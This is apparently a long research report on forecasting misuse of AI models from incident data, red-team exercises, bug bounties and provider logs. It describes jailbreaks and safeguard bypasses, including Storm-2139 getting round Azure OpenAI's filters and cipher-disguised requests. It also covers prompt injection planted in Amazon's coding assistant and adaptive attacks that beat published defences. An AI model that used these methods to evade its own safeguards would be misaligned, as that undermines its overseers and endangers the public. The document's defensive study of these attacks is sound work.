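Only two of the 18 incidents are clearly misuse of a generative model. In one, malware called LAMEHUG used a language model to write commands, then ran them on infected computers in Ukraine. In the other, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-2139 entered customers' accounts on the Azure OpenAI Service and built tools to bypass the service's safeguards, so that users could make sexual images of celebrities. The second is also the only incident built around jailbreaking. A looser definition of misuse would bring the total to six by adding the sale of a deepfake tool to fraudsters, the hijacking of cloud accounts to run language models, the copying of a model, and malware that used OpenAI's service to relay messages.

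Even these entries vary in detail. The entry for the message-relaying malware has only one technique label, although the attackers had been in the victim's network for months, so it adds nothing to a count of which techniques occur together. Another entry covers an outside researcher's discovery that anyone could register for the private code repository of Clearview AI, a face-recognition company. Two of its four labels describe what an attacker could have done next. Seven of the 18 entries cite at most one source, while good coverage of an ordinary campaign often takes 10 to 15.

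The number of entries also does not measure the amount of misuse. Three Chinese AI companies used about 24,000 accounts and 16 million queries to copy Anthropic's Claude, and MITRE has one entry for all of it. Its entry on hijacked cloud accounts covers only the first report of an attack that was still going on a year later.

Two other public collections, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI incidents monitor, are much larger. They gather news reports of harm involving AI, including accidents and unfair decisions. But a news story about a fraud committed with a cloned voice rarely names the model, and hardly ever explains what the fraudster asked for or which safeguard failed. Only three of ATLAS's 18 incidents cite an entry in the AI Incident Database. AI companies' threat reports contain more of this detail, but the companies choose which cases to describe. Anthropic's study of 832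 banned accounts covers far more cases than ATLAS, but it mainly gives totals and averages, which are not enough to work out which techniques occurred together.

ATT&CK doesn't have many campaigns either. MITRE counted 57 in its Enterprise matrix in October, the same number as ATLAS had case studies in the spring. The difference is that security companies write thousands of reports on network intrusions, whether or not the intrusions get an ATT&CK entry. The Technique Inference Engine was trained on nearly 350 of these reports for every incident in ATLAS.

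### What a small sample can support

The first 46 case studies in ATLAS include 14 of the incidents, which have 74 technique labels when each technique is counted once per incident. Only four pairs of techniques occur together in three or more of these incidents, and an analyst would have guessed all four without any data. Three of the pairs come from the same three identity frauds, in which someone used a product that contains AI, evaded the model and made money. The fourth pair is collecting files from a victim's computer and sending them out.

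Small samples are even less informative about what attackers don't do. Suppose a technique appears in none of *n* randomly chosen incidents. The largest share *p* of all incidents that is still reasonably compatible with this result satisfies

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For 14 incidents, *p* is 19%, so a technique that attackers use in nearly a fifth of cases could be missing from the sample. For the Technique Inference Engine's 6,236 reports, *p* is 0.05%. Jailbreaking is central to one of the 18 incidents. If those 18 were a random sample, the true share of incidents that center on jailbreaking could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 27%.

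One incident is enough, however, to prove that an attack works outside a laboratory. In September 2025 an attacker published a tool that let AI agents send email through the company Postmark, kept it harmless until it had more than 1,000 downloads a week, and then released an update that copied every email to the attacker. This one case gives companies that use such tools a reason to check updates, even though they can't estimate from it how common the attack is.

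### Estimating what nobody has reported yet

Ecologists who catch a few hundred insects can estimate how many species they missed. Two of their standard formulas do this using the number of species caught only once or twice, and they work equally well for estimating how many adversary techniques are missing from public incidents.

The Good–Turing estimate is the probability that the next observation will be of a type not seen before:

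P(new) = *f*₁ / *n*

Here *n* is the number of observations and *f*₁ is the number of types seen exactly once. This works because removing an observation from the data removes its type only if that type was seen once. So *f*₁/*n* is the share of observations that would have been new had they arrived last.

The Chao1 estimate gives a lower limit for the total number of types, including those not yet seen:

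*S*₁ = *S* + *f*₁² / (2*f*₂)

*S* is the number of types seen so far and *f*₂ is the number seen exactly twice. If many types have been seen once and few have been seen twice, many others have probably not been seen at all.

Suppose 200 observations contain 120 types, of which 60 were seen once and 25 twice. The next observation then has a 60/200 = 0.30 chance of being new, and there are at least 120 + 60²/50 = 192 types. ATLAS's labels allow the same calculation with real cases:

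| | Observations | Types | Seen once | Seen twice | Chance that the next is new | Estimated minimum number of types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented case | 200 | 120 | 60 | 25 | 0.30 | 192 |
| First 46 ATLAS case studies | 334 | 121 | 50 | 27 | 0.15 | 167 |
| The 14 incidents among them | 74 | 44 | 27 | 10 | 0.36 | 80 |
| The same 14, with sub-techniques merged | 73 | 36 | 18 | 9 | 0.25 | 54 |

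The incidents have about five labels each, so the next one would be expected to include about two techniques that appeared in no earlier incident. A predictor trained on the earlier incidents could not have learned anything about those two. By contrast, the Technique Inference Engine's data contain 43,899 labels of 611 types. Even if every type had appeared only once, the chance that the next label is new would be 1.4%.

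The 46 case studies together give a lower figure, 0.15, than the incidents alone. Most of the 46 are exercises, so this is the chance of a new technique in the next case study of any kind, probably another exercise, rather than in the next incident. The last row shows how much the result depends on the labels. Merging each sub-technique with its parent reduces the chance of a new type from 0.36 to 0.25, although the attacks are the same.

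"New" also has a narrow meaning here, because every label comes from ATLAS. An unseen type is normally a technique that ATLAS describes but that no incident has yet involved. Neither formula can be used to identify that technique or to describe one that ATLAS lacks.

### How attackers break the assumptions

Both formulas assume that each observation is an independent draw from an unchanging population. This is nearly true of insects in a field over a few days, but not of attackers, because they copy each other, drop methods that stop working and take up new technology.

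Splitting the 14 incidents by date, with seven from before 2023 and seven from later, allows a rough test. The early seven have 30 labels of 20 types, of which 12 appear once and six appear twice. Good–Turing predicts that 40% of later labels will be of types not among the 20, and Chao1 estimates at least 32 types in total. Of the 44 later labels, 29 (66%) were of new types, and the total number of types reached 44. With so few cases, chance could account for much of the gap. But one would expect a gap in this direction, since chatbots became widely used between the two periods and gave attackers new services to abuse.

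Part of the gap also comes from how MITRE adds techniques. When an incident involves something that no existing technique covers, the editors can create one to fit it, so a new incident may add a new type to the taxonomy.

The data violate two other assumptions in ways that matter for planning. The labels in one incident are not independent, because an attacker who steals files will usually also send them somewhere, so 74 labels contain less information than 74 independent observations would. Chao1 also accounts for rare types but not for attacks that victims never notice, which can't appear in the data however often they happen. An attacker who deliberately picks methods that defenders have not seen makes both estimates too low. The estimates are therefore better evidence that a list is incomplete than of how much is missing.

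### Why companies keep incidents to themselves

AI companies see much more misuse than they publish, for understandable reasons. The evidence consists largely of private conversations, which may identify the user or the victims. A detailed account of a safeguard that failed could be used against the company in court or interfere with a police investigation. A company that looks hard for misuse and reports all of it will appear to have a worse problem than a competitor that doesn't look. Attackers can copy a published jailbreak, and even from a description that omits the wording, they can learn what the company is able to detect.

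The incidents in ATLAS give some idea of when organisations report incidents despite these reasons. Security companies, which gain customers and reputation from such discoveries, reported at least eight of the 18. In six cases, the organisation whose product was attacked or abused reported the incident, often when it had a particular reason to do so. PyTorch, which makes software for building AI models, and Amazon had distributed malicious code and needed users to remove it. Microsoft was suing members of Storm-2139. Anthropic presented the copying of Claude as a way around export controls.

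A company that finds a jailbreak in its logs and quietly fixes it has no such reason to publish. Users do not need to install or remove anything, and no outside researcher is about to announce the discovery. The public record therefore probably understates jailbreaks and ordinary misuse more than it understates malicious software, which outsiders can find and analyse.

### What sharing schemes have produced

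In October 2024, MITRE launched a scheme that lets companies submit AI incidents confidentially and receive anonymised reports from others. Its research centre has also worked with companies on ATLAS itself. Cunningham and Dotter credit that project with helping to produce more than 20 case studies, a simpler way for outsiders to submit new ones, and a first "rapid response" report for analysing major incidents quickly. They thank 16 organisations, mostly banks, security firms and consultancies. Microsoft is the only one that runs a leading AI assistant, so the list leaves out most of the companies with large collections of misuse logs.

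MITRE has added 12 incidents to ATLAS since the scheme began. All 12 cite at least one public source, so none relies only on confidential reports, though members may have learned more in private. MITRE has also taken very different amounts of time to add incidents that were already public. It added the copying of Claude five weeks after Anthropic announced it, and Storm-2139 almost 18 months after Microsoft's first account.

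The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, announced an agreement in March 2025 under which its members share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. This could help a company recognise an attacker whom a competitor has just banned. But the members share this information only with each other, so it does not add to the data available to outside researchers.

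Government efforts have so far produced more procedure than data. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* consisted of two exercises in which agencies and companies practised working together on an AI security incident. Such exercises can reveal that participants don't know whom to contact, but they provide no evidence of what attackers do, because the incidents are invented.

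Legal duties to report are more promising because they don't depend on a company's goodwill. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the authorities. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days, and the state must publish anonymised summaries from 2027. But both laws set a high threshold. California's covers events such as deaths or injuries that result from the theft of a model or from loss of control over one. Most jailbreaks and AI-assisted fraud would fall below the threshold. Summaries that combine many incidents also can't show which techniques occurred together.

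Any duty also depends on agreement about what counts as an incident. Researchers at Lumia Security showed that someone with access to a victim's computer could steal login tokens from the desktop versions of Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, then read or alter the victim's conversations. According to MITRE, Anthropic and OpenAI closed the report as informational, and Microsoft replied that the attack did not cross a security boundary. If companies judge real attacks by the same standard, they may not count such a theft as an incident.

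### Red-team exercises as a substitute

With so few incidents, researchers often use exercises instead. The first 46 ATLAS case studies include both, with 32 exercises and 14 incidents. The exercises involve 109 types of technique. The incidents involve 44, of which 32 also appear in the exercises. The exercises therefore cover most of the types of technique seen in the incidents, though some exercises took place after the incidents and so did not anticipate them. The other 77 types in the exercises appear in no incident, so a defender who prepared for every exercise would spend much of the effort on methods that no recorded attacker has used.

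The frequencies differ even more. Since 2023, prompt injection has featured in 14 of the 20 exercises but only one of the seven incidents, and that incident involved unfinished malware whose hidden instructions failed on every model investigators tried. A later attack, in July 2025, came closer to working. The attacker inserted instructions to delete files and cloud resources into Amazon's AI coding assistant, but a syntax error stopped the instructions from running.

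This difference has two plausible explanations. Prompt injection may appeal to researchers because it is new and easy to demonstrate, while criminals still find stolen passwords more profitable. Or criminals may use it without being noticed, since the victim's own assistant carries out the theft. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had exploited EchoLeak, a flaw that let an attacker extract data through its Copilot assistant by sending a single email. That is reassuring about one flaw in a system whose owner could check, but it isn't evidence about systems that keep no record of what their assistants read.

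Exercises can also measure how many people would fall for an attack, which incident reports usually leave out. A researcher published a harmless but booby-trapped add-on for the AI agent now called OpenClaw, and 16 users downloaded and ran it in the first eight hours.

### Bug bounties

Some AI companies run bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report jailbreaks. The reports are valuable because they describe complete attacks on the safeguards that real attackers face. For *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) assembled 28 jailbreaks from Anthropic's bounty programme, British and American government testers, and academic papers. Most came from experienced testers attacking deployed safeguards, whereas earlier studies had relied mainly on academic attacks.

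The jailbreaks in the collection look different from ordinary users' attempts. Nineteen of the 28 (68%) disguise the request with a cipher, whereas only about 10% of conversations involved any encoding when 48 students attacked a small Italian model. The comparison is loose, because Zhu and colleagues chose their jailbreaks for variety and many were developed against safeguards on biological weapons. But those choices are what make bounty data unrepresentative. A company pays for the attacks it is most worried about, so the data contain many elaborate attacks on its strongest safeguards and few of the simple requests that make up most misuse.

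A bounty hunter also succeeds whenever the model complies, even if its answer is wrong, while a criminal needs a correct answer. To test how much this matters, Zhu and colleagues gave Claude models science questions with and without the jailbreaks. The smallest model, Haiku 4.5, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average when jailbroken, but Opus 4.6, working at maximum effort, lost only 7.7%. A jailbreak that earned a bounty on a weak model might therefore have been of little use to an attacker. Stronger models lose less accuracy, so bounty reports on them are a better guide to what an attacker could achieve, though not to what attackers usually try.

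### Providers' logs

An AI provider's own logs come closest to real behaviour. They include failed attempts, which almost never become public incidents. They are also large enough to remove most of the sampling problem. Anthropic's study had 13,873 observations of 482 types. By the Good–Turing formula, the chance that the next observation is of a new type is therefore at most 3.5%, compared with 36% for the incidents in ATLAS.

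That low figure applies only to behaviour that can be labelled with ATT&CK and that Anthropic can detect. It leaves out orchestration, what users did with the answers, and anyone using another company's model. More data from Anthropic would make the estimates more precise but would not fill these gaps.

Without publishing conversations, providers could release a table from their logs with one row per confirmed case, listing only the quarter and the techniques. Outsiders could use it to count which techniques occur together and to test forecasts on later cases. The provider would have to remove some rows, including some of the most informative, because rare combinations might still identify a user or reveal a gap in detection. Outsiders could calculate the Good–Turing and Chao1 estimates from even less data: the number of observations, the number of types, the number of types seen once, and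 the number seen twice. Publishing these four numbers would reveal nothing about any user, and if several providers did so every quarter, outsiders could see how fast unfamiliar techniques were appearing.

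## What happens when attackers adapt and models change

Large logs would solve the shortage of data, but the data would still go out of date. A provider's records from last spring describe people using the models available then, under the safeguards in place then. A predictor trained on those records becomes less accurate as people, models or safeguards change.

### Why forecasts go out of date

If a defender blocks the methods that a forecast ranks highest, attackers who notice will switch to others, and the forecast will lose accuracy fastest where the defender relied on it most.

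New models make new tasks possible. A technique may be rare in past reports only because few attackers had the skill to use it, and a predictor will still treat it as rare after a model has removed that obstacle. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), in tests by the security company Irregular, GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges that involve finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-5.6 Sol, about two months older, solved 34.

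Simulated break-ins show a similar change. In December 2025, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests leading models, found in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that these models still struggled with realistic multi-stage attacks. A year later, Kovacs (2026) reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest practice network AISI had built.

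Providers also block methods of misuse that used to work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company has strengthened its safeguards against hacking with every launch since February. If a model refuses to help a user get into a network, the user may never ask about lateral movement. Requests about lateral movement then become rarer in the provider's logs, even though attackers want it as much as before.

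An analyst needs to know which of these changes has happened. If a new model has made exploits easier to write, she should raise her estimates for every attacker who can use that model. When a provider blocks a jailbreak, she should lower her estimate only for that provider's model, because the same wording may still work on other models.

### How fast the catalogues and the models change

| | New versions in 2026 |
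|---|---|
| ATT&CK, main releases | 28 April, 13 October |
| ATLAS | monthly since the spring |
| OpenAI's leading models, April to September | 23 April (GPT-5.5), July (GPT-5.6), 3 September (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable, June to September | June (Fable 5), 1 September (Fable 5.1) |

OpenAI and Anthropic launched at least four leading models in the 24 weeks between the two ATT&CK releases. The dates come from MITRE, Cunningham and Dotter, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) and the two companies' other launch documents.

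Safeguards can change even faster. OpenAI repeatedly revised its safeguards in the weeks before it launched GPT-5.6, as testers reported weaknesses. Anthropic can make its classifiers more or less cautious without changing the model, and for Fable 5 it set them to block more borderline requests than before.

Monthly releases help ATLAS only modestly. A technique that is ready for inclusion at a random moment waits an average of three months for a twice-yearly release and about two weeks for a monthly one. But ATT&CK's editors took 26 months to add an entry for querying public AI services, and most of that delay was unrelated to the release schedule.

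### How long a jailbreak keeps working

No published study appears to have measured the lifetime of jailbreaks directly. Researchers would have to retest the same jailbreaks on the same product at regular intervals, and allow for those they could no longer test. The standard method, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, multiplies the survival rates of successive periods:

*S* = (1 − *d*₁/*n*₁)(1 − *d*₂/*n*₂)…

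Here *n*ᵢ is the number of jailbreaks still under test at the start of month *i*, and *d*ᵢ is the number that stop working during that month. Suppose researchers start with 100 jailbreaks and 30 stop working in the first month. They then lose access to the product they were using to test another 20. Of the remaining 50, 20 stop working in the second month. The estimated share that survives two months is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. Dividing the 30 known survivors by the original 100 would give 0.30, which wrongly counts the 20 jailbreaks they could no longer test as failures.

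Researchers would also have to agree on what counts as a jailbreak. Shortly after Fable 5 launched, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it, and Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*.

The nearest evidence comes from a test in which OpenAI replayed old attacks on new models. Attacker models wrote a fixed set of prompts to get past earlier GPT models. OpenAI then ran the set on several models without the classifiers that guard its public products. The figures are the share of attacks that each model refused:

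| | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk biology | 11.5% | 5.8% | 97.3% | 73.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 57.0% | 59.0% | 91.5% | 87.5% |

The older models' figures are low partly because the attackers wrote the prompts to beat those models, so the table exaggerates how much safer GPT-6 Astra is in ordinary use. But it does show how badly old jailbreaks can predict what will work on the next model. Half the prompts came from an attacker model that OpenAI had not used to train Astra, so Astra had not simply memorised them.

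GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol came out about three months apart but refused similarly few of the prompts. This suggests a jailbreak's lifetime depends less on how much time passes than on when the provider trains a model to resist that kind of attack. It also depends on the product, since GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model from the same September, failed to refuse about a quarter of the biology prompts.

A jailbreak for an open-weight model can work indefinitely because anyone can download the model, and the developer cannot change their copies. In the summer of 2026, AISI found that two leading open-weight models performed about as well at hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. An attacker blocked by a closed model's provider may therefore need to wait only about half a year for similar help from an open-weight model.

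### How much expert time a new jailbreak takes

AISI has more often measured how much effort it takes to find a jailbreak than how long one keeps working. In its best-known comparison, expert testers attacked two leading systems released six months apart. They looked for a universal jailbreak, one that works across many prohibited requests, and stopped when they found one that got the system to answer most requests about biological misuse.

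| System | Requests | Expert time to find a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| First system, 2024–25 | Biological misuse | 10 minutes |
| Second system, six months later | Biological misuse | over 7 hours |
| GPT-5.5, spring 2026 | Cyberattacks | 6 hours |
| GPT-5.6, summer 2026 | Cyberattacks | often within hours, in every round |

The testers used an already public weakness against the first system but had to invent a new attack for the second. The fortyfold increase is real progress, but it comes from one pair of systems in one of the most heavily defended areas. AISI found that basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on other recent systems.

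The last two rows cover a different kind of request, so they do not continue the trend. The Decoder reports that the GPT-5.5 jailbreak worked on all the malicious cyber requests that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version. For GPT-5.6, the testers could read the safety monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of its policy, which real attackers cannot, so an outsider would probably need longer. OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix the jailbreaks that AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

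Resistance to jailbreaks differs between providers at least as much as it changes over time. In an undated talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, the speaker says jailbreaking takes about 30 minutes for some providers' latest models and five hours for others'. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's summary of its July tests, puts the cost of finding a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol at more than $14,000, over 200 times the cost for Grok 4.5. More capable models are not reliably harder to jailbreak. In data from a public contest, AISI found that general capability explained only about 10% of the variation in models' robustness (R² = 0.097).

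OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra offer some evidence on whether new jailbreaks mostly reuse known parts. In the company's benchmark, neither previously reported cyber jailbreaks nor systematic variations on them led to a working exploit. But searches for new methods, using inside access, did find jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and OpenAI then added defences against them. A forecaster who had listed only variations on old attacks would have missed the ones that worked. OpenAI does not describe the new methods, so they may still have combined familiar parts.

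### Defences that hold only against fixed attacks

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the developers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but many had tested their defences on fixed lists of known attacks. Nasr and colleagues instead let attackers adapt. They used software that repeatedly tried an attack and revised it based on the system's response. They also held an online competition with more than 500 human attackers.

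The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. One defence, a model trained to resist prompt injection, let through 2% of the attacks in a fixed benchmark but 96% of the attacks from software that adapted to it.

These figures show whether each defence could be broken at all, not how often real attackers would succeed. To test this, Nasr and colleagues gave the attackers generous computing power and in some tests let them see a detector's confidence scores. They accept that detectors are still useful against unsophisticated attacks, which may be most of what a provider sees.

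A follow-up on newer models found a similar pattern at much lower success rates. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) used four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests. Three other models voted on whether each apparent success was real. Both Claude models resisted most attacks. Fixed methods of disguising a request hardly ever worked, and most successes came from attacks that adapted to the model's answers.

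Persistence matters as well as skill. If each attempt has an independent chance *q* of success, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 3% chance of success and attempts are independent, an attacker has a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 23 attempts. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who learns from each refusal will do better than this. A provider can limit the number of attempts by banning the account early. A forecast of what persistent attackers will achieve therefore has to include how many attempts the provider allows, which no list of techniques includes.

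### When defenders act on a forecast or publish it

Suppose a provider predicts that, of the next 100 users who try to get its model to write a phishing email despite its safeguards, 70 will use role-play and 30 will encode the request. The provider strengthens its safeguards against role-play. Of the 70 users expected to use role-play, 28 give up and 42 switch to encoding. The provider then records 72 users who encode their requests and none who use role-play. The forecast does badly under the usual scoring, even though acting on it stopped 28 people.

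The provider can avoid this confusion by forecasting separately what users will try if the safeguards stay the same and what they will try if the provider closes a particular route. Even after closing the route, it can partly check the first forecast by looking only at each user's first attempt, because users who haven't yet encountered or heard about the new safeguard will still start with role-play.

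Attackers can also read a published forecast and avoid the jailbreaks it lists. Publishing still helps other providers, who may face the same attackers next. One compromise is to publish broad categories and keep exact inputs private. For example, FAR.AI held back some of its attacks when it published the leaderboard, and OpenAI shows its detailed scenarios for biological misuse only to selected outsiders.

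Keeping a forecast secret makes it hard to prove later that it was right. The forecaster can solve this by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of the forecast on the day she makes it. If the document is long and unpredictable enough, the fingerprint reveals nothing useful about it, but once she releases the text, anyone can confirm that she hasn't altered it.

### Which parts of a forecast last

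Attackers' goals change much more slowly than their tools. A thief who wants a company's data has to get in, find the data and take it out, whichever AI model he uses. ATT&CK's growth is consistent with this. Since 2015 it has gone from 9 tactics to 15, and from 96 techniques to 706 techniques and sub-techniques. Part of that growth is because the editors now cover more systems and divide techniques more finely.

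Anthropic's list of the hacking tasks it wants Fable 5's classifiers to block includes persistence, privilege escalation, lateral movement, command and control, exfiltration and defence evasion. All six were ATT&CK tactics before this year, so the company could have drawn up much of the list without knowing anything about the model.

Two examples show how far this stability extends into the details of an attack. The first is a harmful task, breaking into a network through an exposed server. The GeoServer attackers did this in 2024 and then installed web shells, and the FBI's analysts recorded the same two techniques in the ARTEX attacks of 2026. The second is a jailbreak that disguises a prohibited request, for instance with a cipher.

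| Level of detail | Breaking in through an exposed server | Disguising a request |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Get into the network: unchanged | Get a prohibited answer: unchanged |
| General method | Exploit the server, install a web shell: unchanged | Encode the request: experts still use it, but fixed versions rarely worked on Fable 5 or Opus 4.8 |
| Exact form | People working over several days: some attackers now use agents and take hours | Particular prompts: most of OpenAI's old set failed on GPT-6 Astra |

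A defender in 2026 would still have known from a 2024 forecast which techniques to look for during a break-in. But she would have overestimated how long she had to respond, because some attackers' agents have cut that time from days to hours.

The jailbreak forecast holds for method, but only as a prediction of what people will try. Most of the jailbreaks that Zhu and colleagues collected use a cipher, so encoding remained popular with experts. Whether encoding works depends on the model, the provider's latest safeguards and whether the attacker adapts.

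These are two hand-picked cases, and both techniques in the first are common enough that a popularity baseline would also have predicted them. Broad forecasts also stay accurate partly because, like Microsoft's 2024 list of AI-assisted techniques, they exclude so little.

The same task can become more or less dangerous over time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found it when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have been severe. Today every scanner detects the flaw, so a model that finds it gives an attacker nothing new, and the jailbreak's severity falls to zero on Anthropic's draft scale.

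A security team can therefore plan next year's detection work around techniques, as long as it updates its assumptions about attackers' speed and skill. But a provider deciding which inputs to block needs evidence from its current model and safeguards.

### How to tell that a forecast is stale

The most obvious sign is falling recall on recent cases. Testers keep a copy of the original predictor, score it every month on new cases and compare it with a second copy that they retrain each time. They also count the observations that fit no category in the taxonomy. In this invented example, an observation with no category counts as a technique that the predictor missed:

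| | At the start | Later, if attackers use known techniques in new proportions | Later, if attackers use techniques the taxonomy lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall@20, original predictor | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Recall@20, retrained predictor | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Observations that fit no category | 3% | 3% | 12% |

Retraining restores almost all the lost accuracy in the middle column. It doesn't help in the last column, because the predictor has no label to suggest until someone adds categories. Recall in the last column falls by only four points, although the share of unfamiliar behaviour has quadrupled. If the testers scored only the observations that have labels, recall would stay at about 0.41 and would not reflect the change at all.

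Counting unclassified observations works only if analysts can leave an observation unclassified, which was not possible in Anthropic's study of banned accounts. Catch-all categories, such as those in Iyer and colleagues' taxonomy, cause a similar problem because many new attacks can fit into them without raising the unclassified share. Testers should also watch for sudden growth in these categories.

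Small samples make false alarms likely. When recall is about 0.40 and each period has 125 hidden techniques, chance alone can easily produce a difference in recall of up to 12 percentage points. With 1,000 in each period, a fall of more than about four points is probably real. Testers should also rule out changes in labelling, such as the split of Defense Evasion, before concluding that attackers have changed.

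A predictor can be out of date long before public reports show it. CISA, for example, published its account of the GeoServer break-in 14 months after the attackers got in. AI providers can find out sooner, because they can check their own logs within days. They should record which model and safeguards each user faced, or they won't be able to tell a change in users from a change in the product.

The usual way to update a stale forecast is to give recent reports more weight. A report of age *a* can count for 2^(−*a*/*h*), where the half-life *h* is the age in months at which a report counts half as much as a new one. If *r* reports arrive each month, their total weight equals that of about 1.44*rh* new reports. With ten reports a month, shortening the half-life from two years to three months reduces that total from about 346 new reports to about 43.

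Fast change therefore makes the shortage of public incidents worse. The ranking of intrusion techniques changes slowly, so a half-life of a year or two is probably acceptable, and security companies publish enough reports to support it. Jailbreaks may need a half-life of a few months. There are too few public incidents for that, so only the providers could now have enough recent data to forecast jailbreaks.

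## Other ways to anticipate misuse and what a taxonomy adds to them

An AI provider can learn something about future misuse without waiting for records of past misuse. Before releasing a model, it can test which parts of an attack the model makes easier, estimate how often its safeguards will fail, or have another model search for jailbreaks. After release, it can focus on fixing each new jailbreak quickly instead of trying to predict them. None of these methods requires a technique taxonomy, but one can help with all of them.

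### Which stages of an attack a model makes cheaper

Providers often test hacking ability with capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text. AISI grades its cyber tasks by difficulty, from novice to expert. These grades show how skilled a model is, but not which attacks it will make easier. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, instead organised their tests around the resources an attack requires. They argue that a model is most dangerous where it reduces the resources needed for a stage that used to take a lot of time, money or expertise.

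The team, from Google DeepMind, started with more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, which Google's Threat Intelligence Group had catalogued. These ranged from researching known flaws to automating theft from hacked email accounts. The team used these attempts and records of ordinary intrusions to choose seven typical attacks: phishing, malware, denial of service, interception of network traffic, SQL injection, exploits of unknown flaws, and cross-site scripting (planting malicious code in web pages). It divided each attack into the seven stages of the Cyber Kill Chain.

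To find out which stages cost most, ten of Google's offensive security experts estimated what it would take to repeat 13 famous attacks, such as the WannaCry ransomware outbreak. They assumed a typical Google security expert would do the work without AI. The team converted working days into dollars and called a stage a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of an attack's total cost.

| Stage | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of cost |
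|---|---|---|
| Weaponization (preparing malware and other tools) | 9 | 36% |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19% |
| Actions on objectives (such as stealing data) | 5 | 18% |
| Exploitation | 4 | 10% |
| Delivery | 4 | 8% |
| Command and control | 3 | 6% |
| Installation | 2 | 3% |

If stage *i* makes up a share *c*ᵢ of the cost, and a model reduces the cost of that stage by a fraction *r*ᵢ, the whole attack becomes cheaper by

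Σ *c*ᵢ*r*ᵢ

Halving the cost of weaponization would cut the average attack's cost by about 18%, while halving the cost of installation would cut it by less than 2%.

These shares are rough because only one or two experts made the initial estimates for each attack, and a single case can dominate an average. The SolarWinds espionage campaign alone raises the average cost of actions on objectives from $16,500 to $525,000. The team also chose the 13 attacks for their exceptional impact, so an ordinary fraud may have different bottlenecks. A stage that costs a Google expert little may stop a novice, and a model's help then matters more than the cost share implies.

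The team tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 unpublished challenges that target the bottlenecks. The model solved 11 of them, including only one of the 12 hard ones. Its success rate was 40% on staying hidden, 30% on developing malware, 11% on reconnaissance and 6% on exploiting vulnerabilities. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that models at the time mainly helped attackers work faster and at larger scale. They also found that existing evaluations concentrated on exploitation and neglected evasion and persistence, where models showed considerable potential. An evaluator can find such gaps by using a taxonomy as a checklist, much as a security team finds gaps with a coverage map.

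### How newer models have scored

Later Gemini models did much better on the 12 hard challenges. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) says that Gemini 2.5 models had solved six and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11, two of them through unintended shortcuts that made the task slightly easier. Solving a challenge does not mean that a model can do the task reliably, because it gets between 10 and 200 attempts and one success counts as solving it. A model that succeeds one time in 50 has an 18% chance of solving a challenge with 10 attempts and a 98% chance with 200.

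The company had expected these single-task challenges to become too easy for models, so it had prepared 13 harder ones that simulate whole attacks. For example, a model may have to explore a network, exploit a flaw, map what lies behind it and exploit a second flaw. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of the 13. A model can therefore be good at most of the separate steps and still fail to carry out an attack alone, though it may save a human attacker a lot of work.

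Gemini 3 Pro's results put it above the company's alert threshold for cyberattacks but below its critical level. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the same status, according to an extract from its model card on ConductAtlas, a site that annotates AI companies' documents. The score of zero on whole attacks dates from November 2025. It is a poor guide to current models, because the best of them have since beaten AISI's hardest practice network.

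A taxonomy can provide weights as well as a checklist. Rodriguez and colleagues' benchmark weights techniques by how common they are in real attacks, so a model's progress on a common technique counts for more. But weights based on past use are too low for techniques that were rare only because earlier models were bad at them, so evaluators should also look at the unweighted results.

Shared names would make evaluations easier to combine with other data. The Frontier Model Forum advises companies to write threat scenarios that specify the attacker, the techniques, the stages of the attack and the likely damage. Two companies can compare such scenarios only if they use the same labels. The DeepMind framework uses many ATT&CK names but mixes them with its own, such as "Weak Randomness". It also lists Exploit Public-Facing Application under weaponization, while ATT&CK lists it under Initial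 Access. Anyone who wanted to weight the framework's stages with counts from threat reports would first have to convert the labels.

No taxonomy, however, can show whether a model can perform a technique or combine several into an attack, so Google DeepMind had to build new challenges to test this.

### Forecasting rare failures from a small test

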